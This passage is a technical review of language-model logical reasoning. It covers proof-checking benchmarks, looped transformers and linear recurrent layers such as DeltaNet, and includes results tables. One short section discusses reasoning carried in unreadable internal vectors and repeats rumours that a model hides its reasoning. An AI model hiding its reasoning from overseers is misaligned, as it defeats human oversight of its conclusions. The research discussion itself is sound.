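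Of the six models, GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of answers correct across all puzzles and levels, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70%. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a complete, readable answer in nearly half of cases. Most models began to fail at the third level of Boolean satisfiability, while GPT-5 Pro solved all six. Almost every model failed at Sudoku, which ordinary constraint solvers handle easily, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved even the first level.

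A model that executes the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate fails abruptly if the solution gets much longer from one level to the next, as the table for the Tower of Hanoi shows. The sharp drops that Utsho and colleagues found, mostly between the third and fourth levels, therefore don't establish their conclusion that the models depend on brittle shortcuts. They drew this conclusion because they had reasoned in advance that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while a model that matches patterns should fail abruptly.

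They suggest that reliable reasoning will probably require explicit memory, external solvers or a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods. The experiment did not compare any of these with an ordinary model, so it can't show that they would help. The six models also differed greatly, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to a limit that all language models share.

### Proofs that a program can check

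Having a model write a proof and checking every line with a program is a more direct test of logic than checking a list of moves, which can be correct without showing how the model arrived at it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* does this with ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks, and covers 24 models released since late 2024. The proof languages are simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and the statements are symbols such as A4, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

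One task consists of 300 theorems about combinatorial problems, translated into true-or-false statements. Each line of a proof must cite the earlier lines it uses and follow from them. In another task, the model has to prove that at least one gate in a circuit is faulty, given how the gates should work and a wrong output. A third task uses a *Hilbert system*, a sparse logic with only three axiom patterns and one rule of inference, where even "if A then A" takes five lines to prove. In other tasks, the model checks a finished proof and has to locate any error.

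These are some results from 2026, in per cent. The proof-writing scores allow for small slips that the checking program can repair.

| Model | Combinatorial theorems | Faulty circuits | Hilbert system | Checking proofs | Checking, faulty proofs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 94 | 71 | 96 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 87 | 39 | 84 | 64 |
| Grok-4 | 48 | 26 | 16 | 86 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 14 | 14 | 93 | 75 |
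| o3 | 22 | 39 | 12 | 83 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The rows run from GPT-4o, which lacks extended reasoning, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, the newest models in the test. Developers have released stronger models since these early 2026 results, so the figures don't show the current limit. The baseline for the checking scores is 82%, which a program would get by approving every proof, since only 53 of the 300 contained errors.

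The hardest theorems depend on a fact about all the premises together. Suppose pipes connect each pair of three tanks, and each tank must have an odd number of open pipes. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. Adding up the open pipes at each tank counts every open pipe twice, so the total must be even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd total. ProofGrid gives the model only a long list of formulas that doesn't mention pipes or counting. Even the best models did poorly on these theorems. They are also hard for standard Boolean satisfiability solvers, whose basic method needs extremely long proofs to imitate counting.

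Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at finding hidden structure that involved relations between objects. In more than a dozen cases, it identified a list of formulas as a map-colouring problem, found four points that were all connected to each other, and proved that three colours were not enough. The formulas were newly generated, so the model probably did not retrieve a memorized proof.

### Errors that a model can recognise

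Many of the invalid steps were elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2 concluded "A15" from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded "A4" from "if A4 then A10" and "A10", although A10 can be true when A4 is false.

The researchers tested whether the nine strongest models could recognize their own logical errors. They collected every proof of a combinatorial theorem in which one of these models had made a logical error, picked one invalid step from each, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave correct counterexamples. Their average difficulty ratings were all below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

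The benchmark's *Epistemic Stability Index* turns this into a score. If $f$ is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, then

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + 5f)}{\log 6}.$$

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and a model that does so in every proof scores 0.

| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, out of 300 | ESI | Logical errors per 100 lines |
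|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 (19%) | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 (20%) | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 79 (26%) | 0.53 | 3.1 |
| Grok-4 | 82 (27%) | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 (30%) | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 (38%) | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 (41%) | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 160 (53%) | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 (54%) | 0.27 | 3.6 |

The logarithm makes the index easy to misread. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* itself interprets GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that a proof contradicts the model's own judgment. The true share is 19%. The index also favours models that give up. An empty proof contains no invalid steps, and o3 quite often submitted one, which helps explain why it scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 despite proving half as many theorems. (On the definition of reliability by Pan and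 colleagues, though, admitting defeat is better than offering an invalid proof.)

The last column can be used to test the formula $p^L$ on real proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 1,046 logical errors at a rate of 2.5 per 100 lines, so its proofs averaged about 140 lines. If the errors had been independent, only about 3% of proofs of that length would have been free of them, but 80% of its proofs were. The errors were clustered, with an average of 17 in each faulty proof, perhaps because a model that makes a mistake in one part of an argument repeats it in others. The formula therefore greatly underestimates the share of error-free proofs here. Because of the clustering, a low average error rate also doesn't guarantee that any particular proof has few errors.

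The models rejected all their sampled errors, which suggests that they could catch many of them by rechecking their work. It doesn't show that 99% repair is achievable. The researchers asked about isolated steps that were all invalid, so a model that rejected everything would have done just as well. When models checked whole proofs, false alarms were their most common mistake, and GPT-5.2 wrongly found errors in 12% of the valid proofs. To repair a proof, a model also has to replace the bad step with a good one, which may be impossible if the overall plan is wrong. A program like ProofGrid's checker would at least find the invalid steps without false alarms.

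The models could apply the rule they needed in isolation, but they did not always apply it in the middle of a long proof. An architecture that kept intermediate results more exactly might help, and so might training that rewards valid steps instead of right answers. ProofGrid can't separate the effects of architecture and training, because it compares finished models that differ in both.

### Unfamiliar rules

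Validity depends only on the stated rules, so a reliable reasoner should be able to follow rules that contradict what it learned in training. If a prompt defines "+" as subtraction, then 7 + 3 is 4. A model that answers 10 has used the usual meaning of "+" instead of the one it was given.

The NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins (CosmicAI) describes in *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* (November 2026) how its researchers tested 11 models on short computer programs with redefined symbols. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols such as "+" and "−", and another replaced those symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The models had to predict a program's final result, identify which rule applied, and trace the execution step by step.

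Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on all three tasks, but it too failed when the programs contained nested loops and other complex structures. That failure may have little to do with the new meanings, because such programs take more steps to execute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so the models are older than the date of the summary suggests.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports a similar result for rules that are new but not misleading. In the task about faulty circuits, each line must apply a named rule in exactly the form the prompt prescribes. GPT-5.2 proved 87% of these theorems when the checker repaired small slips, but only 12% when it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 94% to 44%. On the combinatorial theorems, where a line may draw any conclusion that follows from the lines it cites, strict checking lowered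 the two models' scores by only four or five percentage points. Both models could usually plan a proof, but had far more trouble following unfamiliar rules on every line.

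## Running the same layers repeatedly

Chain of thought gives a transformer more serial steps by having it write tokens and read them back. A looped transformer instead gets more steps by running the same layers several times before it produces each token. The layers can be ordinary, so this is among the smallest changes to the network that researchers propose.

### How the loop works

An ordinary 32-layer transformer has 32 different sets of weights and uses each set once in a forward pass. A looped transformer of the same depth might have a block of only four layers and run it eight times. If $h^{(0)}$ stands for the vectors of the input tokens and $f_\theta$ for the block, with weights $\theta$, the update rule is

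$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, R-1.$$

A block of $L$ layers runs $R$ times, and the output of each pass becomes the input of the next. The network's answer is computed from the final output, $h^{(R)}$. This takes about as much computation as running $L \times R$ different layers once each. Many designs put a few unshared layers before and after the loop, and some add the original input again on every pass.

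Software can raise the number of loops for a harder problem because that number is not part of the weights. The hand-built BERT described earlier needs one layer for each round of deduction plus two more, so a 96-layer version can run at most 94 rounds. A looped version could store the deduction layer once and run it 200 times for a manual with 200 rules. That is always enough if every useful round adds at least one conclusion.

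### What a logarithmic number of loops adds

Some problems need far fewer loops. Suppose every rule in a manual has a single condition, and the network must determine whether one statement leads to another. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* describes a transformer that solves this for any number of statements $n$ by looping a two-layer block about $\log_2 n$ times. The transformer first records which statements lead directly to which others. On each loop, it checks for every pair A and C whether A leads to some B that leads to C. This doubles the length of the chains it has covered, so ten loops are enough for 1,000 statements.

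A fixed-depth transformer probably can't do this at every size, and neither can one that writes only about $\log n$ tokens. However, the construction needs a separate position for every combination of three statements, and the input has to supply these positions as blank filler tokens. 100 statements require a million filler tokens, and a 256,000-token window fits only about 63 statements.

Looping helps much less when rules have several conditions. Chaining such rules is P-complete, so a logarithmic number of loops can't be enough for every set of rules unless every problem in P can be solved very quickly in parallel, which most theorists doubt. The network may need as many loops as there are rules.

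*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also tests how much depth ordinary transformers need when trained on the unbreakable group of 60 rearrangements. Handling sequences twice as long took about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more entries. Extra depth helped roughly as the theory predicts, at least in the best of several training runs at each size.

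### Why a fact learned once can serve at any step

Sharing weights may also change what a network learns. Suppose a model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing out any steps. It must find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, and both facts are in its weights. In an ordinary transformer, early layers typically make the first look-up and later layers the second. If training has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the computation has already passed them by the time it needs that fact. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so it can look up the fact on a later pass.

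Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by training small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. Each fact linked one entity to another by one of 200 relations. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 questions that each combined two facts. But 5% of the facts never appeared in these questions, and the hardest test had nearly 2,000 questions that combined only those facts.

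An ordinary four-layer transformer failed this test completely. An eight-layer one also failed, no matter how long it trained, although it did as much computation as a four-layer block run twice. The looped networks learned to answer the questions, but slowly and in three stages. They first memorized the training questions, which took the network with four loops about 100 passes through the data. Much later, they could answer questions that combined facts in new ways, if they had seen those facts in other combinations. They began to combine the remaining 5% of facts only when they were nearly perfect at this. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 passes with four loops and 7,000 with two.

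Kohli and colleagues also decoded the networks' internal vectors. On the hardest questions, the eight-layer transformer found the intermediate entity only from about its seventh layer, too late to look up the second fact. The looped network found the entity during the first loop and used the next loop to look up the second fact.

This is a difference in learning rather than expressivity. An eight-layer transformer could answer the questions if it stored every fact in both its early and late layers, but training does not encourage this for facts that appear only on their own in the training data. A model can also solve the problem without looping by writing "John Lennon" before it continues, because the second look-up then starts from the first layer. Kohli and colleagues deliberately excluded such written steps.

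### When the facts are in the prompt

A logic problem usually states its premises, so every layer can look them up and they don't have to be duplicated in the weights. But each layer of an ordinary transformer still has to learn its own copy of the procedure for using them.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Inside the Loop*, using prompts that listed the links of a 16-node ring in random order and asked which node lay a given number of links ahead. They compared a four-layer block, run eight times, with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which had eight times as many weights. The table gives the number of training runs, out of five, that learned every distance from 1 to 15. The learning rate sets how much training changes the weights at each step.

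| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Ordinary, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

At a lower learning rate, ordinary transformers did almost as well as the looped ones, so the top row alone doesn't show that they can't learn this task. Looping mainly made training succeed under a wider range of settings, which is a smaller advantage than making the task learnable. Kohli and colleagues used a single learning rate, so it would be worth testing a lower one on their task, although they note that earlier work on ordinary transformers found the same failure.

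### Chains longer than those in training

In a further experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of more than two facts, lengthening the chains whenever a network reached 95% accuracy. They then tested each network on longer chains than it had seen. After training on chains of up to 12 steps, a network that used six loops in training solved chains of 14 steps, and one that used eight loops reached 19. Both needed more loops in the test than in training to do this. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers learned some chains of more than two facts, but did not solve chains longer than those they had trained on.

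Too many loops made the answers worse again. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. The gap grew at first, peaked and then shrank as the model ran more loops. Researchers call this effect *overthinking*. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make the answer wrong. Varying the number of loops at random during training slowed the decline.

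An earlier version of the experiment had seemed much more impressive, because networks trained on up to 40 steps did well at 80. To check this result, the researchers took a 60-step question and replaced the network's internal vectors, one at a time, with vectors from another question. The answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations, because in that dataset those were nearly enough to determine where the chain ended. The researchers removed this shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, and the results above come from that version. A test of long reasoning can evidently overstate what a looped network has learned, as the deduction tests did for BERT.

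Neither kind of network performed well on longer chains in Sesodia and colleagues' task. With a ring of 32 nodes, the three looped networks could follow 6, 0 and 1 links, and the ordinary networks could follow only one each.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Two small networks brought looping to wider attention in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has two modules, one of which updates its state more often than the other. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, replaces them with a single two-layer network. Both produce a draft answer, feed their internal state back in and improve the draft, for up to 16 rounds in training. They learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, multiplied by variations such as rotations and relabelled colours. Their published scores, in per cent, were:

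| | Weights | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55 | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million or fewer | 87 | 85 | 45 | 8 |

ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The language models of early 2025 scored zero on the same Sudoku puzzles, although they had thousands of times as many weights. Those scores are old, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*).

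The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and then tested which parts of the design mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only a few percentage points. Training the network to improve its own drafts over several rounds roughly doubled the score. Consistent with this finding, the Tiny Recursive Model dropped the two-module hierarchy and did better than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The foundation also found that most of the score came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles themselves, and that training on other puzzles helped little.

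Repetition helped, but the more elaborate architecture mostly did not. Each of these networks solves only one family of puzzles with a fixed format. The Tiny Recursive Model's Sudoku score comes from a version without attention, a design that suits a small grid of fixed size but would not suit rulebooks of varying length.

### Looped language models at equal compute

The best-known looped language models are Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports that each has about three billion weights and often matches much larger ordinary models. Extra loops help such a model up to a point. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested Huginn on writing short programs. On one standard set of problems, Huginn solved none when run with four loops, 12.8% with eight, 24.4% with 16 and 25.6% with 32.

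However, every loop also costs as much computation as a set of new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore compared models that all run 20 layers for each token, with between one and eight loops. They described a looped model by its *effective size*,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of weights outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number inside it and $r$ the number of loops. If $\varphi$ were 1, a repeated layer would be as useful as a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. Across 116 training runs, the best fit was $\varphi = 0.46$. Running a block four times was then worth $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

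A comparison by Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, has a similar result. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the accuracy is an average over ten language tasks:

| Model | Different layers | Layers run | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 9.49 | 45.3% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 9.98 | 44.9% |
| LoopFormer | 3 | 24 | 10.28 | 44.8% |
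| Plain loop | 3 | 24 | 10.91 | 42.9% |

LoopFormer, which takes its progress through the loops as an input, performed nearly as well as the full-size model while storing an eighth as many layers. But the ordinary 12-layer model performed slightly better than LoopFormer with half the computation.

Some newer designs narrow the gap. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that plain looped models do strictly worse than ordinary ones at equal compute, but that looped *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token uses only some of the weights, slightly outperform ordinary models without experts. Different loops in these models can use different weights, which partly undoes the sharing. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models still did better than looped ones. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, November 2026) reports that looped models of up to three billion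 weights beat comparable versions of OLMo 3, an ordinary open model, when trained on the same amount of text but not with the same amount of computation. A looped model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) approached an ordinary model with 3.9 billion weights on reasoning and reading comprehension. It used 37% as many weights and the same computation per answer, but took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

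Predicting text depends heavily on stored knowledge, and a looped model has fewer weights to store it in, so these comparisons could undervalue looping for deduction. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, but found no difference clearly larger than the variation between runs. Their models were probably too small to settle the question. So far, there is good evidence that looping saves memory, but little that it makes a language model more reliable at logic for the same amount of computation.

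### Unstable training and the question of when to stop

Small changes in a block's output can grow when the block processes its own output many times. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of the values in a network's vectors increases with each loop, which destabilizes training with many loops. They explain that most large looped mixture-of-experts models use only two loops because more loops quickly stop helping and can harm performance. To counter this, they shrink the changes each loop makes and add the input again every time.

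In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, each block initially left its input unchanged, which kept training stable. With standard starting weights, five runs that differed only in their random seed behaved very differently. Some solved harder problems with more loops, one gained nothing, and three got worse when they ran for too long.

A system also needs a way to decide how many loops to run. A common rule is to stop when another loop hardly changes the output probabilities. In Kohli and colleagues' tests, this often stopped the network too early, while it was still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring the network to be confident in one answer. That rule worked on their chains, but it can still stop a model that is confident in a wrong answer. Ciccone and colleagues point out that looped models trained with a fixed number of loops tend to fail with any other number. *Parcae*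 (2026), a study of looped language models, found that the gains from adding loops after training level off predictably.

### Why long chains break down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined what goes wrong inside two kinds of looped transformer when given chains of look-ups much longer than those in training. The tiny three-layer networks were trained on chains of at most 11 steps.

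One kind of looped network adds the input again on every loop and keeps its current result in a single position at the end of the sequence. With 30-token inputs, it got only 5.5% of the steps in a middle stretch right. When the researchers replaced the vector holding that result with the corresponding vector from a run on a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network could still apply the rule, but the result it was carrying had deteriorated.

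The other kind, which Kohli and colleagues used, passes its results from one position in the sequence to the next. Liang and colleagues found that in this design a vector can contain the right information in a form that the next step can't use. After a few more loops, they could still read the right entity from the vector 96.9% of the time, but the network's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector, which encodes the difference between a new result and an old one, raised the score to 0.698.

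Neither network was good at correcting itself. If $h_k$ is the probability of a first error at step $k$, the probability that a chain of $K$ steps contains no errors is

$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - h_k).$$

If the error rate were constant, the probability of getting every step right would be $p^L$, as in the discussion of long derivations. In these networks the error rate rises with depth, so accuracy on long chains falls faster than this formula predicts.

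Written steps have an advantage over loops because each token gives the next step an exact symbol to start from, whereas a loop passes on its vectors, including any inaccuracies. It might therefore make sense to use loops for short stretches of reasoning and written tokens to record the results, though training could also teach a network to correct errors in its own vectors.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

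A looped model can do much of its reasoning in vectors, which people can't read directly but researchers can sometimes decode. In most of Sesodia and colleagues' successful runs, a simple classifier recovered the nodes along the path in the right order, usually about one per loop. When a network had fewer loops than links to follow, it covered several links in a single loop. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the answer position with those from a prompt with a different starting node, the network completed that other prompt's path, so the decoded steps contributed to the answer.

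But the researchers knew the correct intermediate steps in advance, and other tasks may not have a readable step at each stage. Liang and colleagues trained networks on a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the current number by a new one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Some networks solved longer chains than they had trained on, although most of the intermediate numbers were hard to find in their vectors. A network can reach the right answer through different steps from the ones a person would check. If the next multiplier is 10, for example, the current numbers 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network doesn't have to keep them apart.

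Decoding a full-size model is even harder. Sesodia and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Huginn that found little evidence that each loop performs one reasoning step. Raschka reports unconfirmed rumours that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers and hides its reasoning.

Unreadable steps are a particular drawback in logic, where both the inference and the answer must be correct. A looped model can still write out a proof after it has found an answer, and a program can then check that proof line by line, however the model arrived at it.

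## Adding layers that keep a running state

Looping adds steps before each token, whereas a recurrent layer takes one step per token as it reads the text. At each step it updates a *state*, a fixed-size block of numbers, much as someone reading the maintenance log might update their notes. Recurrent networks are older than transformers, but they were slow to train because they had to process each text one token at a time. Newer *linear* recurrent layers avoid this, and several large language models now combine them with attention.

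### How a sequential update can run in parallel

A linear recurrent layer stores a matrix $H$ and updates it at token $t$ by the rule

$$H_t = A_t H_{t-1} + B_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ determines what happens to the old state, and $B_t$ adds new information. In most designs, the network computes both from the current token. Two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form:

$$H_{t+1} = (A_{t+1}A_t)\,H_{t-1} + (A_{t+1}B_t + B_{t+1}).$$

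Two neighbouring updates in these layers can be combined into one, so during training the hardware can merge updates in pairs instead of working through the text in order. Traditional recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function after every update, which prevents their steps from being combined this way.

### Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

Two well-known early designs, S4 and Mamba, restrict the matrix $A_t$. S4 uses the same matrix at every token. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so each number in the state gets its own multiplier and the numbers never mix. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that both designs stay within TC0, like transformers. The proof relies on the fact that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply the matrices $A_t$ together in both designs. For S4 the product is a power of one matrix, and for Mamba it is a list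 of products of ordinary numbers.

Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but swapping bays 1 and 3 and then bays 3 and 5 gives a different result from making those swaps in reverse order. In the experiments on groups of 60 rearrangements, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, although often fewer than transformers did.

The proof doesn't apply if the matrices can take any form and depend on the token. Merrill and colleagues built such a layer, and a single one learned to track the unbreakable group of 60 elements at every length they tried. But using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation, and a long product of unrestricted matrices can grow without bound or shrink toward zero. Practical designs therefore need matrices that take less computation and keep the product stable, but still mix the numbers in the state.

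### A swap and an average

DeltaNet and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, build each matrix from a single vector. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this version of the update:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

$S_t$ is the state, $y_t$ is the output and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The key $k_t$, value $v_t$ and query $q_t$ play much the same roles as in attention, and $k_t$ is scaled to length 1. The state works like a lookup table. Adding $v_t k_t^{\top}$ stores a value under a key, and multiplying by a matching query retrieves it. The expression in brackets changes what the state already holds under $k_t$, and $\alpha_t$ makes all old contents fade. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. The original Gated DeltaNet uses $\beta_t$ where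 this version uses $2\beta_t$.

That factor of 2 matters for tracking swaps. Suppose part of the state is the row (7, 3), because pump 7 is in bay 1 and pump 3 is in bay 2, and the next log entry swaps them. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the largest change that each version can make is

$$I - kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

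The first matrix turns (7, 3) into (5, 5), so we can no longer tell which pump was where. The second turns (7, 3) into (3, 7), as required.

Both matrices preserve the sum of the two numbers and multiply their difference by a fixed factor, which is an *eigenvalue* of the matrix. A swap reverses the difference, so it needs an eigenvalue of −1. In the original version the eigenvalue is $1 - \beta_t$, which is never negative, so the difference can shrink but can't change sign. Doubling $\beta_t$ extends the range to between −1 and 1 without extra computation. With five bays, $k$ has nonzero entries only for the two bays being swapped, and a single layer can in principle follow a log of any length.

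Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proposed this change in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They proved that a linear recurrent network whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative can't even compute parity for strings of every length. On a long string of ones, its state either keeps growing or settles down, and with limited precision the network eventually can't distinguish odd counts from even ones. With an eigenvalue of −1, the state can change from $h$ to $1-h$ at every 1, so it alternates between 0 and 1 however long the string is.

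However, the proof assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network with non-negative eigenvalues in which rounding produces the alternation. Negative eigenvalues are therefore a reliable way to get this behaviour, but not the only way.

### Tests on rearrangements and program variables

Grazzi and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 256. The second task was arithmetic with remainders, such as working out 3 + 2 − 4 modulo 5. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs:

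| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Arithmetic with remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Mamba also did badly on rearrangements of five objects with either range, as expected from a diagonal matrix. A single layer of DeltaNet fully learned to track swaps with the extended range, while five layers with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length.

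DeltaNet makes at most one swap per token in each layer, while a rearrangement of five objects can require four swaps. When each token could stand for any rearrangement, every network failed within 30 tokens. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet follow about 50 rearrangements.

In these tests, the training data gave the correct state after every entry. Language models usually learn from text that mentions the state only now and then. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by rewriting the five-object problem as Python sessions. Commands such as `a, c = c, a` rearranged five variables, and an occasional print revealed part of the result. The networks had 280 million weights and learned only by predicting the next token. They trained on sessions of up to 64 commands, with a print after at most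 eight.

DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task in all five training runs and stayed accurate at 128 commands with a print after every 16. The transformer and the original DeltaNet did not learn to do this reliably. Siems and colleagues traced the tracking to one head in layer 12, whose coefficient ($2\beta_t$ in the equation above) was nearly always 2, the value that gives a swap. Accuracy dropped when they restricted that head to non-negative eigenvalues, but not when they did the same to other heads in the layer. This is unusually direct evidence that a network learned the mechanism the theory describes.

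It doesn't follow that a language model with suitable layers will learn to use them from ordinary text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty:

1. variables that a program sets only once;
2. variables that it can overwrite with a new value;
3. variables that it updates from their own old value, as in `x = x + 5`;
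4. variables that it can set from one another, which includes swaps.

Networks with recurrent layers trained directly on these tasks generalized fully to longer sequences on the first three levels and to a limited extent on the fourth. Transformers failed to generalize even on the first. But none of the pretrained language models tested, including open models that combine recurrent layers with attention, solved the third level robustly. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but their scores on the others fell as sequences grew longer and were close to zero on the hardest problems.

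### When the text leaves something open

A log doesn't always record exactly what happened. Suppose pumps A, B and C are in bays 1, 2 and 3, and an entry reads "bays 2 and 3 may have been swapped". If an inspector then finds pump B still in bay 2, pump C must be in bay 3.

Siems and colleagues show why this easy inference is awkward for a linear layer. A natural state for the problem is a table of probabilities. After the uncertain entry, the probability that C is in bay 3 is ½. After the inspection, the layer can set the entry for B to 1 and rule out the alternatives for B, but raising the entry for C to 1 would require dividing by the total remaining probability, which is not a linear operation. The entry for C therefore stays at ½, and it halves each time the same two events happen again, to ¼, then ⅛. Later parts of the network can rescale the numbers when they read the table, but only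 until the entry becomes too small to represent.

Siems and colleagues showed the problem for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but did not prove that every other way fails. It is still a concern for logic, where premises often leave several possibilities open and a later premise rules some out.

A nonlinear recurrent layer could rescale its state at every step, but it brings back the old difficulty of having to process training texts in order. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest using very few such layers. In their tests, replacing one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with a nonlinear one improved accuracy about as much as replacing them all, with little effect on training speed. The gains were on general language tests, so the effect on deduction is still unknown.

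### What a fixed-size state forgets

Attention keeps data about every earlier token, while a recurrent state stays the same size however long the text gets. In the Olmo models discussed below, a full attention layer needs 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, and a recurrent layer needs about one. However, a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long list.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove that a purely recurrent model must fail on tasks with too many possible long answers, such as sorting a long list, however long its chain of thought. The model's output depends only on its state, and a fixed-size state has a limited number of possible values. Long proofs could cause similar trouble, because their last lines may cite any earlier line.

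The proof doesn't cover hybrids, whose attention layers keep a growing record, or models that can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory. Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba model with such a memory on sums of up to five digits, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers.

### Why a mixture can do more than either part

Suppose a text begins with a long list of every pump's serial number and whether that pump is overdue for service. The text then names the five pumps in the bays and gives a log of swaps. The question is whether the pump now in bay 1 is overdue.

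A recurrent network can follow the swaps but can't remember the whole list if it is long enough. A transformer of fixed depth can look up any entry but, if TC0 and NC1 differ, can't follow every log. A hybrid can use recurrent layers to find the pump and then attention to look up its status. It can also look up all five pumps first and then track their statuses through the swaps. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues prove this separation between hybrids and either architecture alone for an equivalent problem about program variables that point into a list of bits.

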